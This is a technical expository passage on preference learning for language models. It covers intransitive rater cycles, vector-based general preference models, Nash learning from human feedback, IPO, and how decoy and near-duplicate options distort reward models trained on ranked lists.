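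Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with noise can explain these choices. That holds if the noise is the same for every item, as their null model assumes. But a single ordering can also violate the strong condition if some items are noisier than others, as in the joke example above. Something like this seems to have happened with DeepSeek-R1 14B, whose choices sometimes put Denver third among the 50 cities, almost level with New York, and sometimes 41st. Triples that included Denver violated the strong condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples.

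Unequal noise can't explain every case. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These majority choices form a cycle within one rater, so no ranking fits all three. Chawla and colleagues attribute such cycles to a mixture of several consistent orderings inside one language model, as Regenwetter and colleagues do for people. In most cases, a statistical model with several orderings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as Bradley–Terry. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same pattern.

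Most of the models also violated the strong condition on the two factual tasks, even though cities have one true order by population and isotopes have one by half-life. A cycle in a language model's verdicts can therefore come from patchy knowledge of particular items, without any conflict of values.

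## Preference models that allow cycles

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, whatever caused it. A model can instead predict each comparison directly, with a function $s(A,B)$ that takes two answers to the same prompt and returns the log odds that raters prefer the first. The function must be skew-symmetric, meaning $s(A,B)=-s(B,A)$, so that the two probabilities for a pair sum to 1. Bradley–Terry is the special case $s(A,B)=s_A-s_B$. In general, the values for A over B, B over C and C over A can be anything, so their sum need not be zero, as it must be under Bradley–Terry.

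The most direct way to build such a function is to train a language model to predict the choice from the prompt and both answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out two drawbacks in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. The prediction changes with the order of the answers, so the function isn't truly skew-symmetric. It also takes more computation. A reward model scores 100 answers in 100 passes through the network, while a pair model needs 4,950 passes to compare them all, or 9,900 to run each pair in both orders.

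### A vector for each answer

Zhang and colleagues' general preference model avoids both problems. The network reads each answer once and returns a short vector instead of a score, and a fixed formula compares the vectors. In two dimensions, with $(a_1,a_2)$ for answer A and $(b_1,b_2)$ for answer B, the formula is

$$s(A,B)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1=|a|\,|b|\sin(\theta_B-\theta_A)$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the vectors and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ their directions. A beats B if B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A.

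This model can represent rock, paper and scissors with three vectors of length 1, with rock at 0°, scissors at 120° and paper at 240°. Going from rock to scissors to paper and back to rock, each step is 120°, so each option beats the next with log odds of $\sin 120°=0.866$, a probability of 70%. The cycle sum is 2.60. Multiplying all the log odds by 4 raises the probability to 97%.

Bradley–Terry is a special case of the same formula. If every answer's vector is $(r,1)$, where $r$ is its reward, then $s(A,B)=r_A-r_B$. The tips of these vectors all lie on a straight line that doesn't pass through the origin, so the vectors can't go around the origin and form a preference cycle.

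The model splits longer vectors into pairs of coordinates. Each pair contributes a term like the one above, and the model adds the terms with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of length $2n$ can reproduce any table of log odds among $n$ answers, though their experiments used between 2 and 8 coordinates. The mathematics predates language models, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to a version of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, generalised to allow cycles. The model needs about as much compute as a scalar reward. Comparing 100 answers takes 100 passes, plus a few multiplications for each of the 4,950 pairs.

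### What "best" means without a score

A cycle has no top answer, so training needs a different goal from the highest reward. The usual replacement applies to policies, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, as a language model does. Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the probability that raters prefer an answer drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. The goal is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

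In a game where two players each pick a policy and the raters decide who wins, the best choice is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, because the game treats both players alike. This policy is called the Nash equilibrium or the von Neumann winner.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 80%. The solution is to answer A one sixth of the time, B half the time and C one third of the time. Against this mixture, A wins with probability

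$$\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.7)+\tfrac13(0.2)=0.5$$

and the same sum for B and C also gives 0.5. Since no single answer beats the mixture, no policy does. Each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, which can look odd. C has the best average record, and Bradley–Terry fitted to equal numbers of votes would score it 0.41 above A and B, which tie. But a policy that always answers C loses to one that always answers B, so the equilibrium relies most on B.

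Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that such mixtures serve a divided public better. In their example, one group of raters prefers B to A, another A to C and a third C to B, and each group is indifferent between all other pairs. If the groups are equal in size, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. If the first group makes up 31.3% of raters and the others 34.3% each, A earns the highest reward and a reward maximiser always answers A. The equilibrium changes only slightly, to 34.3% each for A and B and 31.3% for C.

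The contrast would be smaller in practice, because this comparison leaves out the KL penalty. A's reward is only 0.02 higher than C's and 0.04 higher than B's. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, ordinary RLHF would produce a model that answers A 40% of the time, C 33% and B 27%.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium is a mixture exactly when no answer beats every other by a majority, and that the mixture then uses at least three answers. They also show that an answer that beats every other becomes rare as the number of answers, $n$, grows. With three raters who follow Luce's rule, the probability that one exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. Like their cycle theorem, this result concerns a small panel. Nash learning on the whole population's probabilities would always give the answer with the highest weight,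 unless the top weights tie.

Win rate and average reward can rank policies differently even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example in which answers A, B and C score 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the language model must produce A twice as often as B. Mixing A and B in that ratio earns an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always answering C, yet raters would prefer C to the mixture 50.5% of the time.

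### Nash learning from human feedback

Wang and colleagues first set this goal for learning from human feedback, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Munos and colleagues made it practical for language models. They train a pair model on raters' choices, then look for the equilibrium, keeping the KL penalty for both players.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than climbing a reward. A model that trains against its current self can chase the cycle, from rock to paper to scissors and back. The average of all its past versions settles down, but storing and running them all is costly. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses an opponent partway between the current model $\pi_t$ and the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

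$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Each step starts from the opponent's probabilities and raises the probabilities of answers that tend to beat the opponent. For a small set of answers whose probabilities the algorithm can adjust freely, the latest model provably converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

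Munos and colleagues tested a version of their method for neural networks on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best setting, which used an opponent close to the current model, beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons. Pure self-play won 48.9%, the setting with an opponent closest to the starting model won 28.4%, and training against the fixed starting model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show that either their method or RLHF is superior, because the two used different learned preference models and the settings weren't carefully tuned. The experiment also doesn't show that cycles in the raters' choices affected the result.

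### Identity preference optimization

In 2023, Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which drops the Bradley–Terry formula but needs neither a game nor a separate preference model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives their general objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

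where $y$ comes from the model in training, $y'$ from a fixed opponent $\mu$, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If $\Psi$ is the log odds and Bradley–Terry holds, the solution is the same as DPO's. IPO sets $\Psi(q)=q$, so the model maximises its plain win rate. The choice matters most near certainty. In log odds, going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 50% to 91%.

The resulting loss looks like DPO's with a square in place of the logistic function:

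$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and a share $p$ of raters prefer A. The optimal gap between their log ratios is $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$ under IPO and $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}/\beta$ under DPO. With $\beta=0.1$, a 73% majority gives 2.3 under IPO and 9.9 under DPO, and a 95% majority gives 4.5 and 29.4. If the raters are unanimous, IPO's gap is 5, while DPO's grows without limit. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes IPO's main purpose as correcting DPO's behavior when preferences are nearly certain, where DPO overfits and the KL penalty stops working.

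IPO drops Bradley–Terry but still gives each answer one number, its win rate against an opponent $\mu$. The solution reweights the starting model by the exponential of that number divided by $\beta$. IPO therefore turns a cycle into a ranking that depends on the opponent. In the example with 70%, 60% and 80%, C has the best win rate against an opponent that gives all three answers equally often. Against an opponent that gives C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, B comes first with 56%, ahead of C with 52%. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows in general that IPO's solution depends on both the sampling of answers and the starting model. If the opponent is instead the current model, IPO becomes self-play and its target is the Nash equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that this version converges but finds a possible limit on its stability,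 which the paper's own method is meant to remove.

The fixed target gap also causes problems when the labels are transitive. Suppose raters always prefer A to B and B to C. With a target of 5 per pair, IPO puts A and C 10 apart. Adding the label "A over C", which also has a target of 5, shrinks that gap to 6.7. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that the added label should strengthen the case for A. IPO can also rank answers wrongly when some pairs are compared far more often than others. In a small example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), one pair supplies 50 of 60 comparisons, the model has a single adjustable parameter, and both DPO and IPO put the three answers in the wrong order.

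### Splitting preference into a score and a cycle

General preference models treat a clear difference in quality and a cycle as the same kind of thing, and a two-dimensional one can't hold both at once. Rock, paper and scissors spread around the whole circle, but an answer that beats all three would need them all within half a turn of itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add an ordinary reward to the vector model:

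$$s(A,B)=(r_A-r_B)+c(A,B)$$

where $c$ is a general preference model. They call the sum the hybrid reward-cyclic model.

The idea rests on a theorem that any table of log odds splits uniquely into differences between scores and a remainder that averages zero for every answer. Each answer's score is its average log odds against the whole set, including itself. In the earlier example, where raters preferred A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 75%, the scores are 0.65, 0 and −0.65. The remainder is 0.199 for A over B, B over C and C over A, a small pure cycle in which each value is one third of the cycle sum.

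Huang and colleagues also claim that, however many dimensions its vectors have, there is some cycle to which a general preference model can't add a dominant answer. But their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance. If those vectors can change, the four-dimensional construction elsewhere in the paper can represent the same cycle with a dominant answer. The practical case for the hybrid therefore depends on how easily it learns. On artificial data with a cycle and a dominant answer, the hybrid found the dominant answer sooner than the four-dimensional vector model and ended up more accurate.

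They then trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested how often each picked the better answer on RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the best vector length for each model, next to Zhang and colleagues' earlier results.

| Test and base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
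| RewardBench, Gemma 2B (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B (Huang and colleagues) | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B (Huang and colleagues) | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

Zhang and colleagues' model led Bradley–Terry by 7.4 points on Gemma 2B, but the lead fell to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues retrained both models, mostly because Bradley–Terry did better. The hybrid scored highest in every test that included it, but small design changes can shift scores by as much as its margins. For example, removing the fixed vector length from the larger hybrid on Llama 8B raised its RewardBench 2 average from 70.67 to 71.25, above the best result in the table. Huang and colleagues also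 cite the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers, 74.51% against 73.53% on Llama 8B. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, in which case the lead is one question.

### Where the gains come from

These benchmark gains can't come from predicting cycles, because the benchmarks contain none. A RewardBench item pairs a better answer with a worse one, and RewardBench 2 asks for the best of four. A scalar reward could get every item right. The vectors must be helping in some other way, perhaps by giving the network more capacity or by absorbing inconsistent labels in training so that those labels distort the score less.

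The tests that do contain cycles use artificial ones, not choices made by raters. Zhang and colleagues took answers rated separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changed which quality decided each pair so that the comparisons formed a loop. Their model reached 100% accuracy on all four sets, while Bradley–Terry scored between 50.0% and 62.9%, which they describe as random guessing. But no ranking can get more than two of the three pairs in such a loop right, so Bradley–Terry came close to its maximum of 67% on three of the sets.

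The "cyclic" part of Huang and colleagues' model also seems to learn ordinary answer quality. It is purely cyclic only if the answers' vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). When the average isn't zero, this part gives each answer a typical advantage over the rest, which works as a quality score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may capture some transitive signal.

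Training language models against these preference models has given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Models trained against their vector model had higher win rates than those trained against Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons, but their answers were longer. After the benchmark's correction for length, their win rates were lower in 10 of the 12.

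Huang and colleagues did better on the corrected measure. With preference models built on Gemma 2B, three rounds of training gave 40.1% for Bradley–Terry, 40.3% for the vector model and 43.0% for the hybrid. With Llama 8B, the hybrid and Bradley–Terry both scored 40.6%. Their best results, 44.8% with Gemma and 41.9% with Llama, came from a schedule that starts with the scalar part and phases in the cyclic part. The cyclic part has a weight of zero in the first round and only 0.42 by the third, against 1.58 for the scalar part. After the first round, the Gemma version with this schedule scored 40.3%, compared with 37.4% for ordinary Bradley–Terry and 39.7% for the full hybrid. The cyclic part can't explain any of that lead, because its weight was still zero. The schedule also doubles the scalar part in that round, which may explain some of it.

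### Whether a mixture is the right response to a cycle

The case for mixing answers is much stronger when a cycle comes from groups who want different things than when it comes from inattention. For example, three answers might contain one, two and three factual errors, with the tone getting nicer as the errors increase. Raters who overlook a difference of one error but notice a difference of two will choose in a cycle, like Tversky's employer. A careful rater would always choose the first answer, but if the majorities are equal, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, so the user gets more errors than necessary two thirds of the time.

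Both cases can produce the same three probabilities, as can patchy knowledge in a language-model rater, so a preference model can't be used to tell them apart. Representing cycles accurately helps detect them, but whether to optimise for a cycle depends on its cause. Identifying the cause takes other evidence, such as a second look at the same answers by raters with more time.

### The case for a single score

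*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) raises the question of why one wouldn't always use a model with fewer assumptions, since nobody knows in advance whether a person's preferences are transitive. The extra computation is a good reason to avoid pair models, but vector models need little more than a score does. A better reason is that a reward is easier to optimise, because it gives training a fixed target and lets a developer choose the best of 100 answers by sorting them. An equilibrium depends on an opponent that changes during training. Even the self-play method in both sets of AlpacaEval experiments reduces preferences to a single number per answer in each round, by averaging the answer's win probability over a handful of samples from the current model.

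A score is also easier to inspect. A developer who suspects that a reward model favours flattery can check by reading the highest-scoring answers. With a vector model, the developer first has to choose which answers to compare against, because an answer has no rank on its own.

A more flexible model also needs more data. For the 32 language models in Xing's Arena analysis, a separate probability for every pair would take 496 numbers, compared with 31 for Bradley–Terry, and most of those pairs had too few votes to use. A vector model needs fewer numbers than a full table, but it can learn a cycle only from repeated comparisons between the items in that cycle, which ordinary training sets rarely contain.

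## When other options change the choice

The cycles in the last two sections come from comparisons of two answers at a time. Bradley–Terry's second assumption is that adding a third answer leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. People violate this assumption when they choose among products and gambles, and adding a third option sometimes reverses which of the first two most people prefer. The consequences for a reward model depend largely on whether its raters see more than two answers at a time.

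### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Write $P(A\mid S)$ for the probability that a rater picks A from a list S. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that

$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(B\mid S)}=\frac{P(A\mid S')}{P(B\mid S')}$$

for any two lists $S$ and $S'$ that both contain A and B. Each probability can fall as the list grows, but the ratio must stay the same.

Luce's choice rule extends Bradley–Terry to a list of any length:

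$$P(A\mid S)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{\sum_{k\in S}e^{s_k}}$$

Dividing this by the same expression for B cancels the sum and leaves $e^{s_A-s_B}$, which doesn't depend on the rest of the list. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, raters choosing between A and B pick A 73.1% of the time and B 26.9%. Adding C changes the shares to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, but the ratio of A to B stays at 2.72. Conversely, if every probability is positive and independence holds, each option's probability in the longest list can serve as its weight, and those weights give the right ratios in every shorter list.

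The Plackett–Luce model is the ranking version of Luce's rule, which Liu and colleagues used in their theorem on Condorcet cycles. The rater repeatedly picks a favourite from the answers that remain:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{s_{y_k}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_{y_j}}}$$

The ranking A, B, C then has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Because every step follows Luce's rule, the odds between two remaining answers never depend on the others. A therefore ranks above B 73.1% of the time, whatever other answers are in the ranking.

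If independence holds across all lists, the cycle sum must be zero. Each pair's odds must match its odds in the list of all three answers, where the ratios of A to B, B to C and C to A multiply to 1. Raters who violate independence can still produce comparisons that pass the cycle-sum test.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. Transport researchers illustrate it with buses. Suppose half of all commuters prefer to drive and half prefer the red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which no commuter cares about.

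Commuters split evenly when choosing between a car and a red bus, a car and a blue bus, or a red bus and a blue bus. Bradley–Terry fits these choices perfectly with three equal scores. When all three are offered, half the commuters should still drive, with a quarter on each bus. Luce's rule gives each option a third, so it predicts that repainting some buses would cut the share who drive from a half to a third. With buses in nine colours, it predicts that only 10% would drive.

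The error comes from assuming that the noise in a rater's impressions is independent between options. A commuter who likes the red bus this morning likes the blue one just as much, so in Thurstone's terms the correlation between the two impressions is 1 rather than 0.

Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972) handles duplicates better. The chooser picks a desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option remains. A commuter who starts with "no need to park" drops the car and keeps both buses, while one who starts with "leaves when I want" keeps only the car, however many colours of bus there are. If no two options share a feature, the first feature settles the choice, and the theory reduces to Luce's rule. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) note that the ranking version of Luce's rule is also a special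 case of elimination by aspects.

### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Duplicates are the extreme form of the similarity effect. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, describe this as one of three context effects central to research on choice among several options. All three can be shown by adding a third beer to a choice between two six-packs, one priced at \$1.80 with a quality rating of 50 and the other at \$2.60 with a rating of 70. The odds between the first two move in a direction that depends on which beer is added.

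| Effect | Third beer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | \$1.85, quality 51 | It takes buyers mainly from the \$1.80 beer, so the odds move towards the \$2.60 beer |
| Attraction | \$1.80, quality 40 | It is clearly worse than the \$1.80 beer but not clearly worse than the \$2.60 one, so the odds move towards the \$1.80 beer |
| Compromise | \$3.40, quality 90 | It makes the \$2.60 beer the middle option, so the odds move towards the \$2.60 beer |

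The attraction effect is the most damaging to theories of choice because, unlike the similarity effect, it violates regularity. Regularity means that adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there, and Luce's rule and elimination by aspects both imply it.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two attributes. Some students chose between two options, a target and a competitor. Others also saw a decoy that was worse than the target but not worse than the competitor. Adding the decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases.

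Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. Huber and colleagues attribute this smaller effect to students repeating their earlier answers. Only 2% of choices went to the decoy.

The decoy's position also mattered. Decoys that were especially poor on the target's weaker attribute, such as a lower-quality beer at the target's price, added 13 points to the target's share. Decoys whose only shortfall was a smaller advantage on the target's stronger attribute added 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

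In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) tested 372 students, replicating the attraction effect and introducing the compromise effect. A \$1.90 beer had a 31% share against one rival, 43% with a decoy that favoured it and 19% with a decoy that favoured the rival. In the compromise tests, options gained an average of 17.5 percentage points when they were in the middle, and 9 of the 11 differences were significant. For example, a \$299 television received 48% of choices as the middle option and 23% as the cheapest of three.

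Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they want choose the option that is easiest to justify. He told half the students that the class would evaluate their choices. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger in that group, but the compromise effect hardly changed. Raters whose employer audits their labels may feel a similar pressure to justify their choices.

### How general the attraction effect is

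Nearly all of these experiments described the options with numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with more realistic options, such as drinks to taste or hotel rooms shown in photographs, and found no attraction effect in any of them. Sometimes the decoy seemed to hurt the option it resembled. Adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal grape and cherry reduced the share of people choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, though the difference was only marginally significant.

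They also kept the options the same and changed only the presentation. The table shows the target's share without and with a decoy.

| Choice | Participants | Numbers only | One attribute shown visually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | 507 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles, second study | 791 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions | 240 | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The visual version of the gambles showed the chance of winning as a shaded part of a disc, much like the cards in Tversky's study of cycles. For the televisions, it showed picture quality as a photograph. A larger television study with about 4,000 people again found an attraction effect with numbers and none with pictures.

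These results limit the original finding but also confirm it, since the effect appeared every time options were described with numbers alone. They also fit the 1982 paper, in which Huber and colleagues expected dominance to matter less as options gained attributes, because it would be harder to notice. Trueblood et al. found the effect in perceptual judgements and called it a general feature of human choice, but Frederick and colleagues failed to replicate that result.

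Later experiments have found attraction effects with some visual displays and the reverse with others, so whether options are shown as numbers or pictures doesn't fully explain when the effect occurs. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) proposes that the effect depends on whether people can judge an attribute as a quantity, even by eye.

Written answers are probably more like the Kool-Aid than the numerical tables, because a rater has to infer their accuracy and tone by reading. Two answers also usually differ in so many ways that neither clearly dominates the other. Attraction effects are therefore likely to be weak in most comparisons of text. Similarity effects may be much stronger, because answers sampled from one language model often have nearly the same content.

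### When the rater sees only two answers

If a rater sees only two answers, no third one can change the choice. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the relative odds of choosing two options to be the same in every list that contains both. It doesn't constrain isolated pairs, because each pair appears in only one list. Training on isolated pairs therefore relies on the cycle-sum condition rather than on how people choose from longer lists.

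An attraction effect in a longer list need not mean that pairwise preferences have changed. Huber and colleagues suggest that people might compare every pair on the list and choose the option with the most wins. The target easily beats the decoy but the competitor doesn't, so adding the decoy helps the target overall, even if the preference between target and competitor stays the same. A rater who chose this way would still give stable labels on pairs.

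Raters often rank more than two answers at once, as InstructGPT's contractors did. Developers who split such a ranking into pairs treat each pair as if the rater had seen only those two answers.

An option can also affect a choice even when it is unavailable. Simonson asked students to choose between a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. When the page also described an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When it described an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, only 40% did. In Bradley–Terry terms, the 12-hour battery's score minus the 14-hour battery's was 0.66 in the first case and −0.41 in the second. A rater who has just read a very short or very long answer to the same prompt might judge the next pair differently for the same reason.

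No published experiment appears to have added a decoy answer when people judge language-model outputs, so the size of these effects on human labels for text is still a guess. The experiment would be easy to run. One group of raters would see answers A and B, another would also see a slightly worse copy of A, and the odds of choosing A over B could then be compared between the groups.

### Near-duplicate answers in reward learning

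Similar options can badly distort a reward model trained on longer lists. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) restates the bus problem with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but Luce's rule lowers the probability of "dog" from a half to a third.

They then tested the problem on answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a concise answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also stood in for the human raters, instructed to prefer informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30% of the time. Two reward models were trained on 800 examples each, one using pairs with an answer of each kind and the other using lists of four with one concise answer and three informative ones.

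The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test comparisons. The one trained on lists of four was right less than half the time and tended to score concise answers higher, although most of its raters had preferred informative ones.

The arithmetic is the same as for the buses. In pairs, raters choose the informative answer over the concise one 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85. In a list of four, the three informative answers split that 70%, so raters choose each about 23% of the time and the concise answer 30% of the time. Luce's rule can fit those shares only by giving the concise answer a reward 0.25 higher than each informative answer. With $\beta=0.1$, the next training stage would then multiply the odds of a concise answer by about 12.

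Xu and colleagues prove a more general result for raters who want one of two kinds of answer and are indifferent between answers of the same kind. Let $p$ be the share of raters in the majority, $q$ the share of the starting model's answers that are of the kind they want, and $n$ the number of answers per list. With enough data, the reward favours the minority's kind whenever

$$p<\frac{q-q^n}{1-q^n-(1-q)^n}$$

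The right-hand side is the average fraction of majority-kind answers in lists that contain both kinds. For pairs, this fraction is one half, so any majority is enough. If 80% of the starting model's answers are of the majority's kind, the fraction rises to 66% for lists of four and 77% for lists of nine. For these longer lists, the better the starting model is at producing what most raters want, the larger the majority must be for the reward to favor those answers.

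Xu and colleagues suggest turning each choice from a list into several pairwise wins, though they warn that this may also have flaws. It wouldn't help in the Oppenheimer example. A concise winner beats three informative answers, while an informative winner beats only one concise answer, so concise answers would win an average of 0.9 comparisons per list and informative answers 0.7. This gives the concise answer the same lead of 0.25.

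Complete rankings solve this problem. Raters who prefer informative answers would rank all three above the concise one, and splitting the rankings into all their pairs would recover the correct 70%. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the same rankings would also put the informative answers ahead, but would exaggerate their lead as 1.37 instead of 0.85. The InstructGPT team's method of splitting rankings into pairs is therefore safer than it might look, provided the other answers don't change how raters order each pair.

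Some training methods fail even when raters compare only two answers at a time. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of raters' preferences, uses the logarithm of an answer's probability as its score. Suppose 60% of raters want one kind of answer and 40% want another. Fitting their pairwise choices makes each answer of the first kind 1.5 times as probable as each answer of the second. If there are 10 ways to write the first kind and 100 ways to write the second, the language model produces the first kind 15/115, or 13%, of the time, instead of 60%. Xu and colleagues prove a similar failure for SLiC, another method that scores answers by their probability. They predict that both methods would favour longer answers, because a long answer can be worded in more ways.

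Ordinary RLHF and DPO avoid this version of the problem because they score an answer by how far its probability has moved from the starting model's. The starting model already divides its probability among the different wordings, so extra wordings don't by themselves give a kind of answer more weight. The evidence supports Xu and colleagues' view that the flaw is mild in the standard approach of fitting a reward to pairs and then optimising it. But their experiment used one prompt and simulated raters, and human raters are unlikely to be entirely indifferent between three wordings of the same answer.

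### Language models choosing from lists

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and the other options in a list can also affect these models' judgments. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted Huber and colleagues' decoy design to language models, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) examined the same question for job candidates.

The most detailed measurements come from Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each label on a list. In nearly 300,000 calls, they measured how adding a label changed the log odds between the correct label and its strongest rival. The typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 from random variation between calls. Even a label from an unrelated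 subject, which almost never received any probability, had a detectable effect.

The shifts resembled the similarity effect rather than the attraction effect. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from it and moved the log odds towards the correct label by 0.10. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer, which recreates the bus problem, lowered the correct label's average probability only from 0.656 to 0.640. Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 0.49, so Jev came much closer to human common sense than the rule does. But the paraphrase received about a third of the two wordings' combined probability rather than half, so Jev didn't treat them as fully equivalent.

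Rajput and colleagues also tested a model that scores every label separately, as a reward model scores answers. Adding a label hardly changed its odds, and a paraphrase took probability from the correct label nearly as Luce's rule predicts. On difficult items, though, its accuracy fell from 74.7% with two labels to 57.8% with 255, most of them from unrelated subjects, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed nearly all the dependence on the list but lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. A rater that considers the whole list can therefore be more accurate even though it is less consistent.

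These were classification tasks with correct answers, and Jev isn't a general chatbot. The results show that a machine rater can violate independence, but they don't measure how large the effect is when a language model compares essays or advice.

### Scores that depend on the list

A choice model can allow for all three context effects by letting an option's score depend on the list $S$ it appears in. The model keeps the form of Luce's rule but replaces $s_A$ with $u_A(S)$. Economists call this the universal logit. It can reproduce any set of positive choice probabilities, so it predicts nothing without further restrictions.

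One way to restrict it is to split the score by how many other options are involved:

$$u_A(S)=v_A(\varnothing)+\sum_{k}v_A(\{k\})+\sum_{k<l}v_A(\{k,l\})+\dots$$

The sums run over the other options in the list. $v_A(\varnothing)$ is A's basic score, $v_A(\{k\})$ is the change when option $k$ is present, and $v_A(\{k,l\})$ is an extra change when $k$ and $l$ are both present. If every term after the first is zero, the model is Luce's rule. $v_A(\{k\})$ is negative when $k$ is a rival similar to A and positive when $k$ is a decoy that A dominates. The compromise effect appears as a positive $v_A(\{k,l\})$ when A lies between $k$ and $l$.

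In the bus example, suppose the car and both buses have a basic score of zero, and each bus lowers the other's score by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The weights are then 1 for the car and one half for each bus, so half the commuters drive and a quarter take each bus.

The number of terms doubles with every added option. With nine answers, each answer has 256 terms. Many earlier models therefore kept only the terms for single rivals. They also treated each option as a label with no features, so they can't be applied to new text. Neural networks can use the options' features but usually mix all the terms together.

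Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, try to get both advantages. Their network turns each option's features into a vector, averages information from all the vectors, and uses the average to adjust each vector. Each layer repeats the adjustment and allows interactions with one more option, so a developer can limit the model to interactions among pairs or triples by choosing the number of layers. The paper reports predictions at least as accurate as those of leading alternatives on artificial and real choice data.

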